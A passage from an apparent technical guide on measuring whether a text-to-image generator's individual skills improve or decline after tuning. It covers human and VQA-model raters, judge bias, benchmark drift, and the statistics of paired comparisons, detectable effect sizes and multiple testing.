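| check a colour, number or position | DSG(H) | faulty questions, especially about negation |
| check written text | mark each requested word | ignores the rest of the image |
| check a landmark, product or artist's style | graded similarity to reference images | some disagreement about style remains |
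| find the fault in a long prompt | marked words | slow, and small words inflate the score |
| get a quick overall score | 1 to 5 scale | cannot separate skills within a prompt |
| decide which version people find more faithful | side by side | does not show how often either succeeds |

However, *TIT-Score* (2025), which presents a method for evaluating long prompts, considers absolute scales too subjective for them. It had 15 trained annotators compare pairs of images, with a "Tie" option, and combined their votes into a ranking. Pairwise comparison is sensible for ranking models, but it doesn't show which of a prompt's 20 details the losing image got wrong. The low side-by-side agreement on Gecko(R), which includes many long prompts, is a reason to use more than three raters.

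Side-by-side raters also need to know which question they are answering. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on six criteria and overall. Overall preference correlated strongly with every criterion, including aesthetics, except object adherence (whether the requested objects were present). This may be because the 14 leading open models that generated the images usually drew the requested objects, so the images differed little on that criterion. Either way, an overall preference vote would have been a poor test of whether a model had started leaving objects out.

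The same study found lower agreement on style and visual artifacts than on the other criteria. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute this to raters often choosing "not relevant", for instance when a prompt specified no style. Their agreement figures are rougher than Gecko's because only one person rated each pair, so the researchers had to calculate alpha over each model's ratings instead of over repeated ratings of the same images. Their explanation is still a good reason to ask about style only when the prompt mentions one, which skill tags make possible.

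Eldesokey and colleagues found that agreement stabilised with four or five raters when the template suited the skill, but that agreement on the 1 to 5 scale for visual artifacts was still unstable with six. Their model rankings took longest to stabilise for skills such as style and setting. Gecko used three raters, and a fourth and fifth would probably be worth paying for on those skills.

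## When a model answers the questions instead of a person

Few developers can pay several people to rate every image each time they test a new version of a generator, so a VQA model usually answers the questions instead. Premise 2 (that the ratings measure success at the skill) then depends on that model's accuracy. The model can answer most questions correctly overall but still get most of the questions on one skill wrong. These mistakes can hide a slice change that human raters would find, or produce one that they wouldn't.

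### People and PaLI on the same images

Cho and colleagues had PaLI answer the same DSG-1k questions as their human raters. Its overall match with people, 73.8%, conceals large differences between slices. These were the 2023 scores on the counting source slice:

| Generator | People | PaLI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 48.0 | 70.4 |
| Imagen | 47.0 | 72.1 |
| Muse | 45.2 | 72.5 |

Stable Diffusion scored highest and Muse lowest when people answered the questions, but Muse scored highest and Stable Diffusion lowest when PaLI answered them. A developer who had tuned Stable Diffusion to perform like Muse would have seen a small gain in the PaLI score and a small loss in the human score.

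This reversal could be due to chance, because the generators are less than three points apart on either set of scores. It also disappears in the counting category, where Imagen scores highest, Muse second and Stable Diffusion lowest whether people or PaLI answer the questions.

Other source slices give stronger evidence. On the prompts about body poses, people scored Stable Diffusion at 59.5 and Imagen at 73.1, while PaLI scored them at 89.6 and 89.3. PaLI answered "yes" so often that its scores had little room to rise, so it missed the gap of almost 14 points that people found. On the commonsense-defying prompts, people put Imagen ten points ahead and PaLI put it slightly behind. PaLI agreed with people much more closely on the TIFA160 prompts, where it measured a gap of 7.0 points to their 7.9.

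The categories differ just as much. The last two columns below show how far Imagen scored above Stable Diffusion, in points:

| Question category | PaLI matches people | Imagen's lead, people | Imagen's lead, PaLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 83.6% | +10.9 | +10.6 |
| spatial | 78.3% | +12.3 | +7.4 |
| action | 70.3% | +15.1 | +4.4 |
| counting | 67.4% | +4.8 | +6.6 |
| state, such as "parked" | 62.8% | +9.5 | +1.7 |
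| shape | 53.9% | +10.3 | +4.0 |
| style | 21.1% | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| written text | 13.7% | −3.3 | 0.0 |

The shape, style and text categories have few questions, so their leads are imprecise. The state category has 930 questions, and PaLI's answers there showed less than half of a lead that was clear in people's answers.

PaLI agreed with people least on questions about written text. People answered "yes" to about 3% of these questions and PaLI to about 71%, because PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the image contained any lettering. The 13.7% match looks too low, since those two rates imply a match of between 26% and 32%, and a caption in the paper puts it at about 30%. Either figure is far too low to rely on PaLI for these questions. Not every mismatch was PaLI's error. For one sign that was meant to read "no dogs", Cho and colleagues suspect that people answered "no" because they took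 the question to mean that the sign should say *only* "no dogs".

Specialised tools were of limited help. On the text source slice, adding a program that reads lettering raised PaLI's match with people from 60.3% to 66.8%. (These figures are higher than 13.7% because the slice also includes questions about the rest of each picture.) On the counting source slice, replacing PaLI's counts with those of an object detector lowered the match slightly, from 66.1% to 64.9%.

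### How an answerer's errors distort a change

Some algebra shows what such errors do to a slice change. Suppose people would answer "yes" to a share t of the questions in a slice. The model answers "yes" to a share s of those questions and, wrongly, to a share f of the others. The measured score is then:

m = s × t + f × (1 − t) = f + (s − f) × t

If s and f are the same for the base model and the tuned model, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (s − f). An answerer with the same error rates on both models therefore still makes the change look smaller.

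For PaLI on the DSG-1k counting questions, the "yes" rates and the match rate together imply that the model accepted about 97% of correct counts (s = 0.97) and about 59% of wrong ones (f = 0.59). With those values, a true gain of 10 points would appear as a measured gain of less than 4.

The second danger is that tuning changes s or f. Suppose the tuned generator draws crisper objects but doesn't get the number right more often, and PaLI now accepts 69% of the wrong counts instead of 59%. With t at 0.475, the average for the three generators, the counting score would rise by about five points, although people would see no improvement in the counts.

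Something like this may have happened with colour. The same calculation gives s − f of about 0.45, so the 10.9-point lead in people's answers should have shrunk to about five points. PaLI's answers gave a lead of 10.6 points, which suggests that its errors differed between the two generators and that the close match in the table was partly luck.

### Questions that a model can answer without the image

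Many VQA models share PaLI's tendency to answer "yes", and *What makes a good metric?* examines how much this tendency contributes to the scores. The researchers ran TIFA, DSG and a similar method, VPEval, using the same language model to write the questions and the same VQA model to answer the VQA questions. They then changed one part at a time.

Swapping each image for a random one made scores fall steeply, so the VQA model was using the images. But replacing the VQA model with a language model that saw no image lowered scores only a little. Both results are possible because guessing "yes", or the first option in a multiple-choice question, is usually enough to score well, while an irrelevant picture differs enough from the prompt to change the VQA model's answers. An image with seven statues instead of nine is much closer to its prompt than a random image is, so the VQA model is less likely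 to answer "no" when it should.

The suggested remedy is to add questions whose correct answer is "no". For the prompt about nine moai, a developer could add "Are there eight moai?" A model that accepts any number would then get one of the two questions wrong. The check requires no human raters, so a developer can run it on every slice before trusting the scores.

The study also found that images from the best generator scored higher than real photographs (85.3 versus 83.0 with TIFA on COCO captions). One of the study's explanations is that real scenes are denser and contain more to process. If so, a generator that learns to draw simpler scenes during tuning could score higher because its images are easier to answer questions about.

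### The three repairs in the Gecko metric

Wiles and colleagues kept TIFA's basic method but repaired three faults in an automatic score that is also called Gecko.

1. **Coverage.** A language model asked to write questions about a long prompt tends to skip parts of it. For Gecko, the model first marks every word or phrase that an image could show, such as "red colored" and "dog" in "A red colored dog". It then writes a question for each one.
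2. **Invented questions.** Some questions concern things that the prompt never mentioned. A second model estimates whether each question and its answer are consistent with the prompt, and the method drops those with a very low score.
3. **All-or-nothing answers.** TIFA takes the VQA model's top answer and ignores how narrowly it won. Gecko instead divides the correct answer's score by the total for all the possible answers. If "yes" gets 0.3 and "no" gets 0.2, the question contributes 0.6 instead of 1.

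The researchers added the repairs one at a time and compared the results with people's ratings on the 1 to 5 scale. On Gecko(R), the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with better coverage, to 0.42 with the new scoring and to 0.51 with the filter. On Gecko(S), the same steps raised it from 0.32 to 0.33, 0.37 and 0.48. The filter made the largest difference on this scale, although adding the repairs in a different order might have changed the size of each gain. Replacing the older language and VQA models with Gemini Flash, a newer Google model, raised the correlations further.

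No metric was best at every skill. Gecko did well on complicated language, and DSG did best on compositional prompts. VNLI, a model trained to judge whether a text matches an image, was better on named entities, perhaps because this skill depends on recognising a particular landmark or product.

Two examples show what the repairs changed. Correct images for "A bridge with no cars on it" had lost marks with DSG(H). The automatic DSG score for this prompt was 0.25 for every image, while Gecko's scores were between 0.91 and 0.96, so Gecko avoided the problem with negation. For "The number 0 made of smaller circles", raters who marked words gave Muse's image 1.0 and SDXL's image 0, but Gecko gave them 0.95 and 0.55. Gecko ranked the images correctly but shrank the difference by more than half. A five-point drop in a Gecko score might therefore look larger to people.

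### When generators outgrow their judge

An automatic judge can also become less accurate over time without any change to the judge itself. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call this benchmark drift. They studied GenEval, the detector-based benchmark described in the first section. In its early tests, GenEval's verdicts had matched people's on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues had people judge images from eight generators for all 553 GenEval prompts, with three annotators per image. The table shows the percentage of correct images for five of the generators, from the oldest to the newest:

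| Generator | GenEval's judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The judge model's score was off by about two points for the oldest generator, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. It also scored Qwen-Image six points higher than Gemini, though people found them about equally good.

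GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO photographs, and newer generators produce images that look different from them. Dining tables in COCO are usually photographed from above, with chairs or people around them. When the generator Bagel drew a plain dining table, the detector classified it as a bench, so the image failed. The detector also classified a toothbrush floating above a bus as a bird.

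Reward tuning can also change the look of images, so the same problem could arise between a base model and a version tuned a week later. If the new style makes the detector less accurate, scores will fall for skills that tuning did not harm. Current generators also have little room left to improve on GenEval. When Gemini received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged 96.7% of its images correct.

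### Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2, the replacement benchmark, has 800 prompts that a program assembled from templates. Each has between 3 and 10 atoms, which are single requirements such as an object, a colour, a number or a relation. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per atom and records the probability that the VQA model gives to the correct answer, instead of a pass or fail. For an image with N atoms, where pᵢ is the probability of the correct answer to question i, there are two scores:

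Soft-TIFA AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) ÷ N

Soft-TIFA GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of requirements that the image meets. The geometric mean (GM) estimates whether the image meets all of them, because one probability near zero makes the product small.

The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms. An image generated by Flux showed the wrong number of bicycles and the wrong number of cows. The VQA model gave each correct number a probability of less than one in ten million and each of the other five answers 0.99. The arithmetic mean (AM) is therefore 5 × 0.99 ÷ 7, or 0.71, while the geometric mean (GM) is 0.01.

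Kamath and colleagues compared these scores with the judgments of people, who marked each atom as right or wrong. They measured agreement with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It was 94.5% for GM, 91.6% for TIFA and 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt. VQAScore became less accurate on generators released after the VQA model it used, while GM's accuracy fell less. Breaking the prompt into small questions may make unfamiliar images easier to judge.

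AM is the right version for skill slices because a skill belongs to an atom, not to a whole prompt. AM also tracked human-scored differences between generators more closely than GM did. From Qwen-Image to Gemini, the human score for single atoms rose by 2.4 points and AM rose by 2.0, while the human score for whole prompts rose by 4.2 points and GM rose by 10.8. The choice between AM and GM can greatly affect how impressive a result looks. *EPIC*, which checks images and then edits or redraws them, raised GM on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5% and AM from 79.1% to 90.3%.

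For most skills, Soft-TIFA's scores followed the same pattern as people's. The exception was verbs, such as one animal chasing another, which people scored at 65.0 and Soft-TIFA at 31.4, averaged over four recent generators. The VQA model here, Qwen3-VL, was much too strict about actions, whereas PaLI had been too lenient in 2023. A developer who switches to a newer VQA model therefore can't assume that it will make the same errors as the old one, or even err in the same direction.

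### Making the model show its evidence

Another approach is to make the model locate what it is judging. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) used AI to help write 801 prompts that are very hard for current generators, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, answers easy questions directly ("are there many dice in this photo?"). For most of the hard ones, the method first marks the evidence on the image, for instance by drawing a box around each die. The model checks the marks, and the method tries again if they are wrong. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

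The researchers compared the automatic verdicts with answers from 41 people to 365 questions, taking the majority answer of three people for each question. The verdicts matched the majority answer on 348 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that needed evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when it had to mark the evidence first.

The errors were also much less one-sided than PaLI's. Of the 187 questions that people passed, the automatic method passed 174. Of the 178 that people failed, it passed four. In the notation above, s is 0.93 and f is 0.02, so a true gain of 10 points on a slice would show up as about 9. The questions differ from those in DSG-1k, so this is not a direct comparison with PaLI.

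There are two reasons for caution. First, the same program turned both the people's answers and the model's evidence into verdicts, so a mistake in the program could affect both and not show up as disagreement. Second, the 365 questions cover nine kinds of ability, with only about 40 questions for each, too few to rule out that the model is weak at one of them.

The third problem, which is more serious for a before-and-after comparison, is that the method drops a task when it cannot mark the evidence reliably. Overlapping objects or illegible lettering can cause this. The method dropped more tasks for weaker generators (the correlation between the share dropped and the score was −0.92).

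Suppose a slice has 100 prompts. The base model gets 20 right, and the method drops 30 of its 80 failures, so its score is 20 out of 70, or 29%. The tuned model gets 40 right, and the method drops 10 of its 60 failures, so its score is 40 out of 90, or 44%. The true gain is 20 points, but the measured gain is 16. Having people judge the dropped images would fix this. The method also takes many calls to the vision-language model, about 60 per image on average.

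### A detector that returns the right boxes

Marking objects accurately does not guarantee a score that agrees with people. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that can search for any named object with a language model that supplies synonyms. To check attributes, it crops each object out of the image and asks an open question, such as "What color is the dress?" The question doesn't reveal the expected answer, so a bias towards "yes" can't raise the score.

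The researchers checked 24,012 of the detector's boxes by hand and found that 96.6% were correct. They then compared the final scores with four people's ratings of 500 images on a 1 to 5 scale:

| Category | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| spatial | 0.26 |
| number | 0.24 |
| colour | 0.23 |
| shape | 0.21 |
| texture | 0.13 |
| all categories | 0.22 |

These correlations are weak, and rater disagreement doesn't explain why, because the raters largely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85). The researchers also rounded each image's average rating to a whole number before calculating the overall correlation, which fell to 0.10 without the rounding.

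One possible explanation is that the check of the boxes didn't cover objects the detector missed. Another is the scoring rule, which gives an image with the wrong number of suitcases half marks for them, whether it has one too many or ten. People may not judge it that way.

The categories are hard to rank because each has only 100 images. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.44 for spatial relations and from −0.07 to 0.31 for texture. Still, GenEval did worse on the same images. Its correlation with human ratings in the number category was −0.22, so it tended to give higher scores to images that people rated lower.

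### Which slices still need people

A developer can find out whether an answerer is good enough by having people answer a sample of the same questions about images from both versions of the generator. This gives s and f for each version and each slice, and the developer can then estimate the score people would have given:

t = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

The correction magnifies noise when s − f is small, because it divides by that difference. A 5-point margin of error on the measured score becomes about 13 points on the corrected score with PaLI's values for counting, and about 5.5 points with GenOlympiad's. Uncertainty in s and f widens both margins further. When s − f is below about 0.5, having people answer all the questions in the slice is usually more sensible.

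On present evidence, the work could be divided like this:

| Slice | Who should answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| objects and simple colours | a model, with a human sample | even PaLI matched people on about 83% of these questions |
| position | a model, with a larger human sample | PaLI understated the difference between generators |
| counting | a model that has to mark each object, and people for the images it drops | direct answers accept too many wrong counts |
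| actions | people | PaLI was too lenient and Qwen3-VL too strict |
| written text | people, word by word | PaLI accepted almost any lettering |
| shape, texture and material | people | PaLI matched people on only 54% to 70% of questions, and SANEval's correlations were weak |
| style | people, with reference images | PaLI matched people on only 21% of questions |

The entry for written text is based on models from 2023, and a current model may read signs far better than PaLI did. A hundred human answers per generator version would be enough to reveal an error as large as PaLI's.

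## Deciding whether a skill improved or got worse

With reliable ratings, a developer has two scores for each prompt, one for the base model and one for the tuned model. The developer can still easily draw the wrong conclusion from them, for example by reading too much into an average or mistaking noise for a change.

### Three questions about one slice

For prompt i, let dᵢ be the tuned model's score minus the base model's, with each score averaged over all the images and raters for that prompt. The slice change for a slice S with n prompts is the average of these differences:

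D(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ dᵢ

The standard error of the mean difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. Pairing the scores removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others for both versions.

A developer might want to know three things about a slice, each with its own calculation:

- whether the slice changed, which takes D(S) and its margin of error
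- whether it changed differently from the rest of the suite, which takes D(S) minus the average change on all the other prompts
- how much it moved the overall average, which takes D(S) multiplied by the slice's share of the prompts

The results can look very different. In this invented example, a suite has 1,000 prompts and five skills:

| Skill | Prompts | Slice change | Change on all other prompts | Contribution to the average |
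|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 300 | +0.08 | +0.004 | +0.024 |
| style | 300 | +0.05 | +0.017 | +0.015 |
| position | 200 | +0.02 | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| counting | 100 | −0.10 | +0.041 | −0.010 |
| written text | 100 | −0.06 | +0.037 | −0.006 |
| **whole suite** | **1,000** | **+0.027** | – | **+0.027** |

The average rose by 0.027 although the scores for two skills fell. Colour and style account for 60% of the prompts, so their gains outweigh the losses. If each skill counted equally, the average would have fallen by 0.002. Both averages are correct, but the weights reflect the choices of whoever assembled the suite and may have little to do with what users ask for.

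If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% margin of error on the overall gain is about 0.015, so the gain is statistically significant. The loss in counting, with a margin of 0.05, is also significant. A developer could truthfully report a significant overall improvement and still release a generator that is worse at counting.

Another common mistake is to conclude that tuning helped one skill more than another because only one of the changes is significant. Suppose counting rises by 0.06 and colour by 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.027. Only the counting change passes the usual 5% test. But the difference between the two changes is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the data hardly support the claim that tuning helped counting more.

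### When a colour question depends on an object

Suppose a developer generates 100 images before tuning and 100 after, and checks whether each contains the requested object in the requested colour:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| images containing the object | 80 | 95 |
| images with the object in the right colour | 72 | 76 |
| right colour, as a share of all images | 72% | 76% |
| right colour, as a share of images containing the object | 90% | 80% |

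The colour score rises by four points if colour questions about missing objects count as failures, but falls by ten if those questions are excluded. The DSG rule counts them as failures, so the developer would see only the rise.

The share of all images (the unconditional score) shows how often a user who asks for a red kettle will get one. That has improved. The share of images containing the object (the conditional score) shows how often the generator colours a kettle correctly when it draws one, which is closer to what people mean by skill at colour. That has got worse. The two are linked by a simple product:

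share with the right colour = share with the object × share of those in the right colour

The colour score rises from 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 before tuning to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 afterwards. The gain in objects, from 0.80 to 0.95, added about 13 points, and the loss in colouring, from 0.90 to 0.80, subtracted about 9, if each effect is calculated at the average level of the other factor. A claim that tuning improved colour would therefore fail premise 4 (that the change comes from the named skill).

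However, the conditional score compares different sets of images. The 15 extra objects might be ones that the base model found too hard to draw at all, and they might also be hard to colour. Assume that the 80 images that had the object before still have it. The figures after tuning are then consistent with two very different histories:

- The tuned model gets 72 of those 80 right, as before, and 4 of the 15 new ones. It has lost nothing.
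- It gets only 61 of the 80 right, and all 15 new ones. It has become worse at colours it used to handle.

To tell the two histories apart, the developer can use the same prompts and starting noise for both versions and compare only the pairs in which both images contain the object. The score for those pairs would stay at 90% in the first history and fall to 76% in the second. The result would apply only to objects the base model could already draw, so the developer should report it alongside the other two scores.

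With only 100 images per version, every change except the 15-point gain in objects could also be noise. If the two sets of images are treated as separate samples, the four-point rise has a margin of error of 12 points, and the ten-point fall has a margin of just over 10.

### Counting prompts instead of answers

Premise 3 is that the measured change is larger than noise. Checking it requires a margin of error, which depends on the number of independent observations. If three raters each answer five questions about one image for each of 83 prompts, they give 1,245 answers, but these count as only 83 independent observations.

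This is because the claim is about the skill in general, which extends beyond those 83 prompts. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool that the developer could have asked. Adding a fourth rater or a sixth question would provide more information about an existing image, but none about how the generator handles other counting prompts. The 15 answers about an image also tend to be correlated, since one missing object could make them all wrong.

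Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters for mathematics problems that a program had generated from templates. A language model's score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A textbook formula gives the approximate increase in the standard deviation:

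√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so ten problems per template should multiply the standard deviation by about 2.8. The measured increase was larger, partly because the 100-template draws sampled a large share of a limited pool.

The same could apply to Gecko(S), because some of its prompts share a template. "Text saying 'yellow' in blue letters" and "Text saying 'black' in green letters" are nearly the same test, so twenty such prompts may give much less information than twenty unrelated ones. Grouping doesn't always matter this much. Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. A developer can estimate the correlation, ρ, from earlier results on the same suite.

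The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one difference before calculating anything. Another is to resample whole prompts, with all their images and answers, and measure how much the slice change varies. Bhatnagar calculated intervals this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions together with their paraphrases, and cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

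*TIT-Score* treats 12,832 comparisons between images as independent trials when it calculates the accuracy needed to beat chance. Comparisons that share a prompt or an image are not independent, so the threshold is too low.

### The same raters for both versions

Raters also add noise, and they can bias a comparison if different raters score the two versions. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which several groups of online workers rated the same 200 pictures, half of them from Stable Diffusion. Workers chosen only for age and experience gave the generated images an average of 4.63 out of 5 for matching their captions. Workers who also had to be in an English-speaking country gave the same images an average of 4.18. That difference of 0.45 is larger than many of the changes a developer would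 be looking for.

Cho and colleagues also warn that other raters might not reproduce their human results exactly, although they expect the general trends to hold. A developer who rated the base model last year therefore shouldn't reuse those scores. Bhatnagar had the same person rate both images for a prompt, so a strict rater would lower both scores. He also hid which model had made each image and shuffled the order.

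The number of raters also matters. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images, half real photographs and half generated from the same captions. When they sampled only a few ratings per image, the generated images were sometimes rated as matching the captions better than the photographs did, contrary to the full set of ratings.

### Why to draw several images per prompt

A generator produces a different image from each random starting point, or seed, so one image is a noisy measure of how well it handles a prompt. Miller's formula separates this noise from the differences between prompts:

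variance of the slice change = (ω² + σ²(base)/K + σ²(tuned)/K) ÷ n

ω² measures how much the true change varies from prompt to prompt, σ² is the noise from one image to the next, and K is the number of images per prompt for each version. More images per prompt reduce only the σ² terms. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

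The gain should be largest when the two models are closely related, because tuning then changes the scores on most prompts by similar amounts and ω² is small. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared two training runs of a language model that began from the same checkpoint. The choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much standard error as the randomness of the answers. A base model and its tuned version are related in the same way, but nobody seems to have published the equivalent figures for image generators on these suites.

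New human ratings of old prompts give a rough idea of the noise. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports human ratings of one image for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, collected with a procedure close to the one Kamath and colleagues appear to have used. SDXL scored 53.1%, against 56.6% in the earlier study, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 78.7%, against 77.0%. The gap between the two generators was 25.6 points, compared with 20.4 in the earlier study. Some of that difference may come from different settings, but a five-point shift on 553 prompts is a reason to be cautious about a five-point change on 83.

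Whole-suite scores can be stable across seeds because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts. *WISE* (2025), a benchmark of world knowledge, reports that rankings of generators stayed stable over five seeds. *Images Talk Back* (2026), which uses six seeds per prompt and the same starting noise for every method, reports a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.003 on the overall GenEval score. These results don't show that scores for single skills, which average over fewer prompts, are as stable. Repeating the same prompts with new seeds also can't show how much a score would change with different prompts.

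If every image costs the same to rate, spending the budget on new prompts is better than spending it on more images for old ones, because new prompts reduce every term in the formula. Extra images are useful mainly because the published suites have a fixed number of prompts. Gecko's raters saw one image per prompt from each generator, so we can't tell from their ratings whether a failure came from an unlucky seed or from a prompt that the generator always fails.

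### Gecko's test for a real difference

Wiles and colleagues decided whether two generators differed with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It compares paired scores without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve, which suits ratings that cluster at a few values. Its usual form has four steps:

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's for each prompt, and drop the prompts where the result is zero.
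2. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their sign, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the prompts that favour one model, then those that favour the other.
4. Calculate how often two totals at least this far apart would occur if positive and negative differences were equally likely at every size.

Wiles and colleagues called the model with the higher mean score better only if this probability was below 0.001.

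The test can be significant because many prompts improved, even when the mean score fell. Suppose tuning raises the score by 0.05 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 0.60 on the other 13. The improved prompts have a rank total of 2,485 and the worsened ones 1,001, so the test is significant at p < 0.001. But the mean fell by 0.05, so under the Gecko rule the tuned model would count as significantly worse. That fall is only borderline in an ordinary t-test on the mean (p is about 0.05).

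The generator is slightly better on most prompts and much worse on a few, and both facts matter to a developer. A histogram of the differences would show both. Because a slice change is itself a mean, it is more natural to report the mean with an interval and use the signed-rank test as a check.

The strict threshold is also better suited to ranking models than to detecting when a skill got worse, because it makes false alarms rare but misses more real changes. When Wiles and colleagues found no significant difference between two generators, one may still have been better than the other.

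### How small a change the suites can detect

The smallest change that a test will usually find depends on the number of prompts, the spread of the differences and the strictness of the threshold:

smallest detectable change = (z₁ + z₂) × s/√n

The value z₁ comes from the significance threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The calculation assumes that s is 0.25. Given the spread of single DSG(H) scores on Gecko(S), this would be about right if the two versions' scores had a correlation of just under 0.5. A higher correlation would make smaller changes detectable.

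The 12 skills average about 83 prompts each. If the developer tests all 12, the usual correction (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% threshold by 12, which raises z₁ from 1.96 to 2.87. For a skill of average size, the smallest detectable change is then 3.71 × 0.25/√83, or about 0.10.

| Test | Prompts | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| all of Gecko(S), as one score | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| one skill, chosen in advance | 83 | 0.08 |
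| any of the 12 skills | 83 | 0.10 |
| negation, at the threshold for 12 tests | 19 | 0.21 |
| negation, at the threshold for all 36 sub-skills | 19 | 0.23 |

To detect a change of 0.03 in any of the 12 skills, the developer would need about 950 prompts for each, or more than 11,000 in total. With Gecko(S), the developer can therefore detect a large decline in a skill but not a slight one. With 19 negation prompts, the developer would usually miss a fall from 0.70 to 0.55.

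Even these figures are slightly optimistic for negation, because the formula assumes a large sample. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in the usual intervals.

If half of the variance in the differences comes from the images, generating four images per prompt with each version, instead of one, would lower the detectable change for a skill from 0.10 to about 0.08. Using four times as many prompts would lower it to 0.05.

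Experiments with smaller prompt sets show the same problem. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets from a set of 1,000 captions and recalculated the human scores for four generators. With few prompts, the ranking could change by chance. The paper says in one place that a stable ranking needs more than 100 prompts, and in another that it needs more than 500. Both numbers are higher than the average number of prompts per skill in Gecko(S). The four generators also differed more from each other than two versions of one generator usually would.

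*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) tested the effect of removing concepts from its prompt set. The results did not change with 74 concepts left, but with far fewer, the difference between Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5 was no longer significant. Bhatnagar's originally planned human comparison, on 80 prompts, found a difference of 1.3 points, with an interval from 8.8 points in one direction to 6.3 in the other. A later check of all 398 prompts found a significant difference of 5.5 points.

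As a cautious rule for small studies, Otani and colleagues suggest trusting only gains above 0.5 on a 5-point scale. Gecko's ratings seem to be divided by five, so the equivalent threshold would be 0.10, which is also the smallest change that Gecko(S) can usually detect in a skill of average size.

### Scores near the top or bottom of the scale

A skill that starts at 0.97 can gain at most 0.03, which would almost never be detectable with 83 prompts, but its score can fall much further. A skill that starts near zero has plenty of room to improve but almost none to get worse. So if tuning appears to have left a slice unchanged, the developer should check whether the score had room to move in the direction that matters.

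Ceilings also make it harder to say whether one skill improved more than another. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both five points, but the first removes a tenth of the failures and the second removes half. Comparing odds, the number of successes per failure, can allow for this. Bhatnagar found that tuning multiplied the odds of a correct image by about six on average. If the effect were the same for every skill, one that started at 50% would rise to 86% and one that started at 90% would rise to 98%. The harder skill would gain more points even though the odds of both had increased by the same factor.

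Odds are not always the right scale either, because a user who wants fewer failed images cares about the change in percentage points. The developer should choose the scale before looking at the results, and use odds only for scores that are shares of successes.

### Naming the slices in advance

If tuning changed nothing and a developer tested 12 independent skills at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. With 36 sub-skills, it would be 84%. The largest change is also likely to be partly luck, so it will probably shrink when the developer repeats the test.

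Naming a few slices in advance reduces this problem and makes the test more sensitive, as the table above shows for a single skill. The reward can guide the choice of slices. If it measured counts and positions, those two slices should improve, and a skill it ignored, such as written text, is a good place to look for damage. The other slices are still worth examining, but a surprising result there needs a new test before it counts as a finding.

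For the slices tested together, Holm's method can detect more real changes than dividing the threshold by 12 for every slice. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Bhatnagar used a Holm correction when testing whether automatic verdicts differed from people's. The p-values for three kinds of automatic verdict were 0.006, 0.03 and 0.05 before the correction, and only the 0.006 result was still significant afterwards.

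The same study shows a good way to handle an unexpected pattern. Bhatnagar noticed a large difference between prompts with and without a position in the first human check, then included that comparison in the plans for the next two checks, where the difference appeared again. The repeated result is weaker evidence than it may seem because all three checks used the same 398 prompts, as Bhatnagar acknowledges. New position prompts would have been a stronger test.

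Developers also need to avoid defining slices by the results. If they select the prompts on which the base model did worst, those prompts will tend to score higher in the next round even without tuning, because some of the failures were bad luck. Bhatnagar had defined "hard" prompts partly by the scores of the two models being compared, and so repeated the analysis with a definition that used neither model's scores and reached the same conclusion.

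### Using the other slices to steady a small one

The 19 negation prompts are too few to give a precise answer, but the other skills provide some information about what size of change is plausible. Partial pooling combines the two by moving each slice change part of the way towards the average:

pooled estimate = w × D(S) + (1 − w) × average change, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the slice change, and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across skills. A noisy slice has a small w, so its estimated change moves further towards the average.

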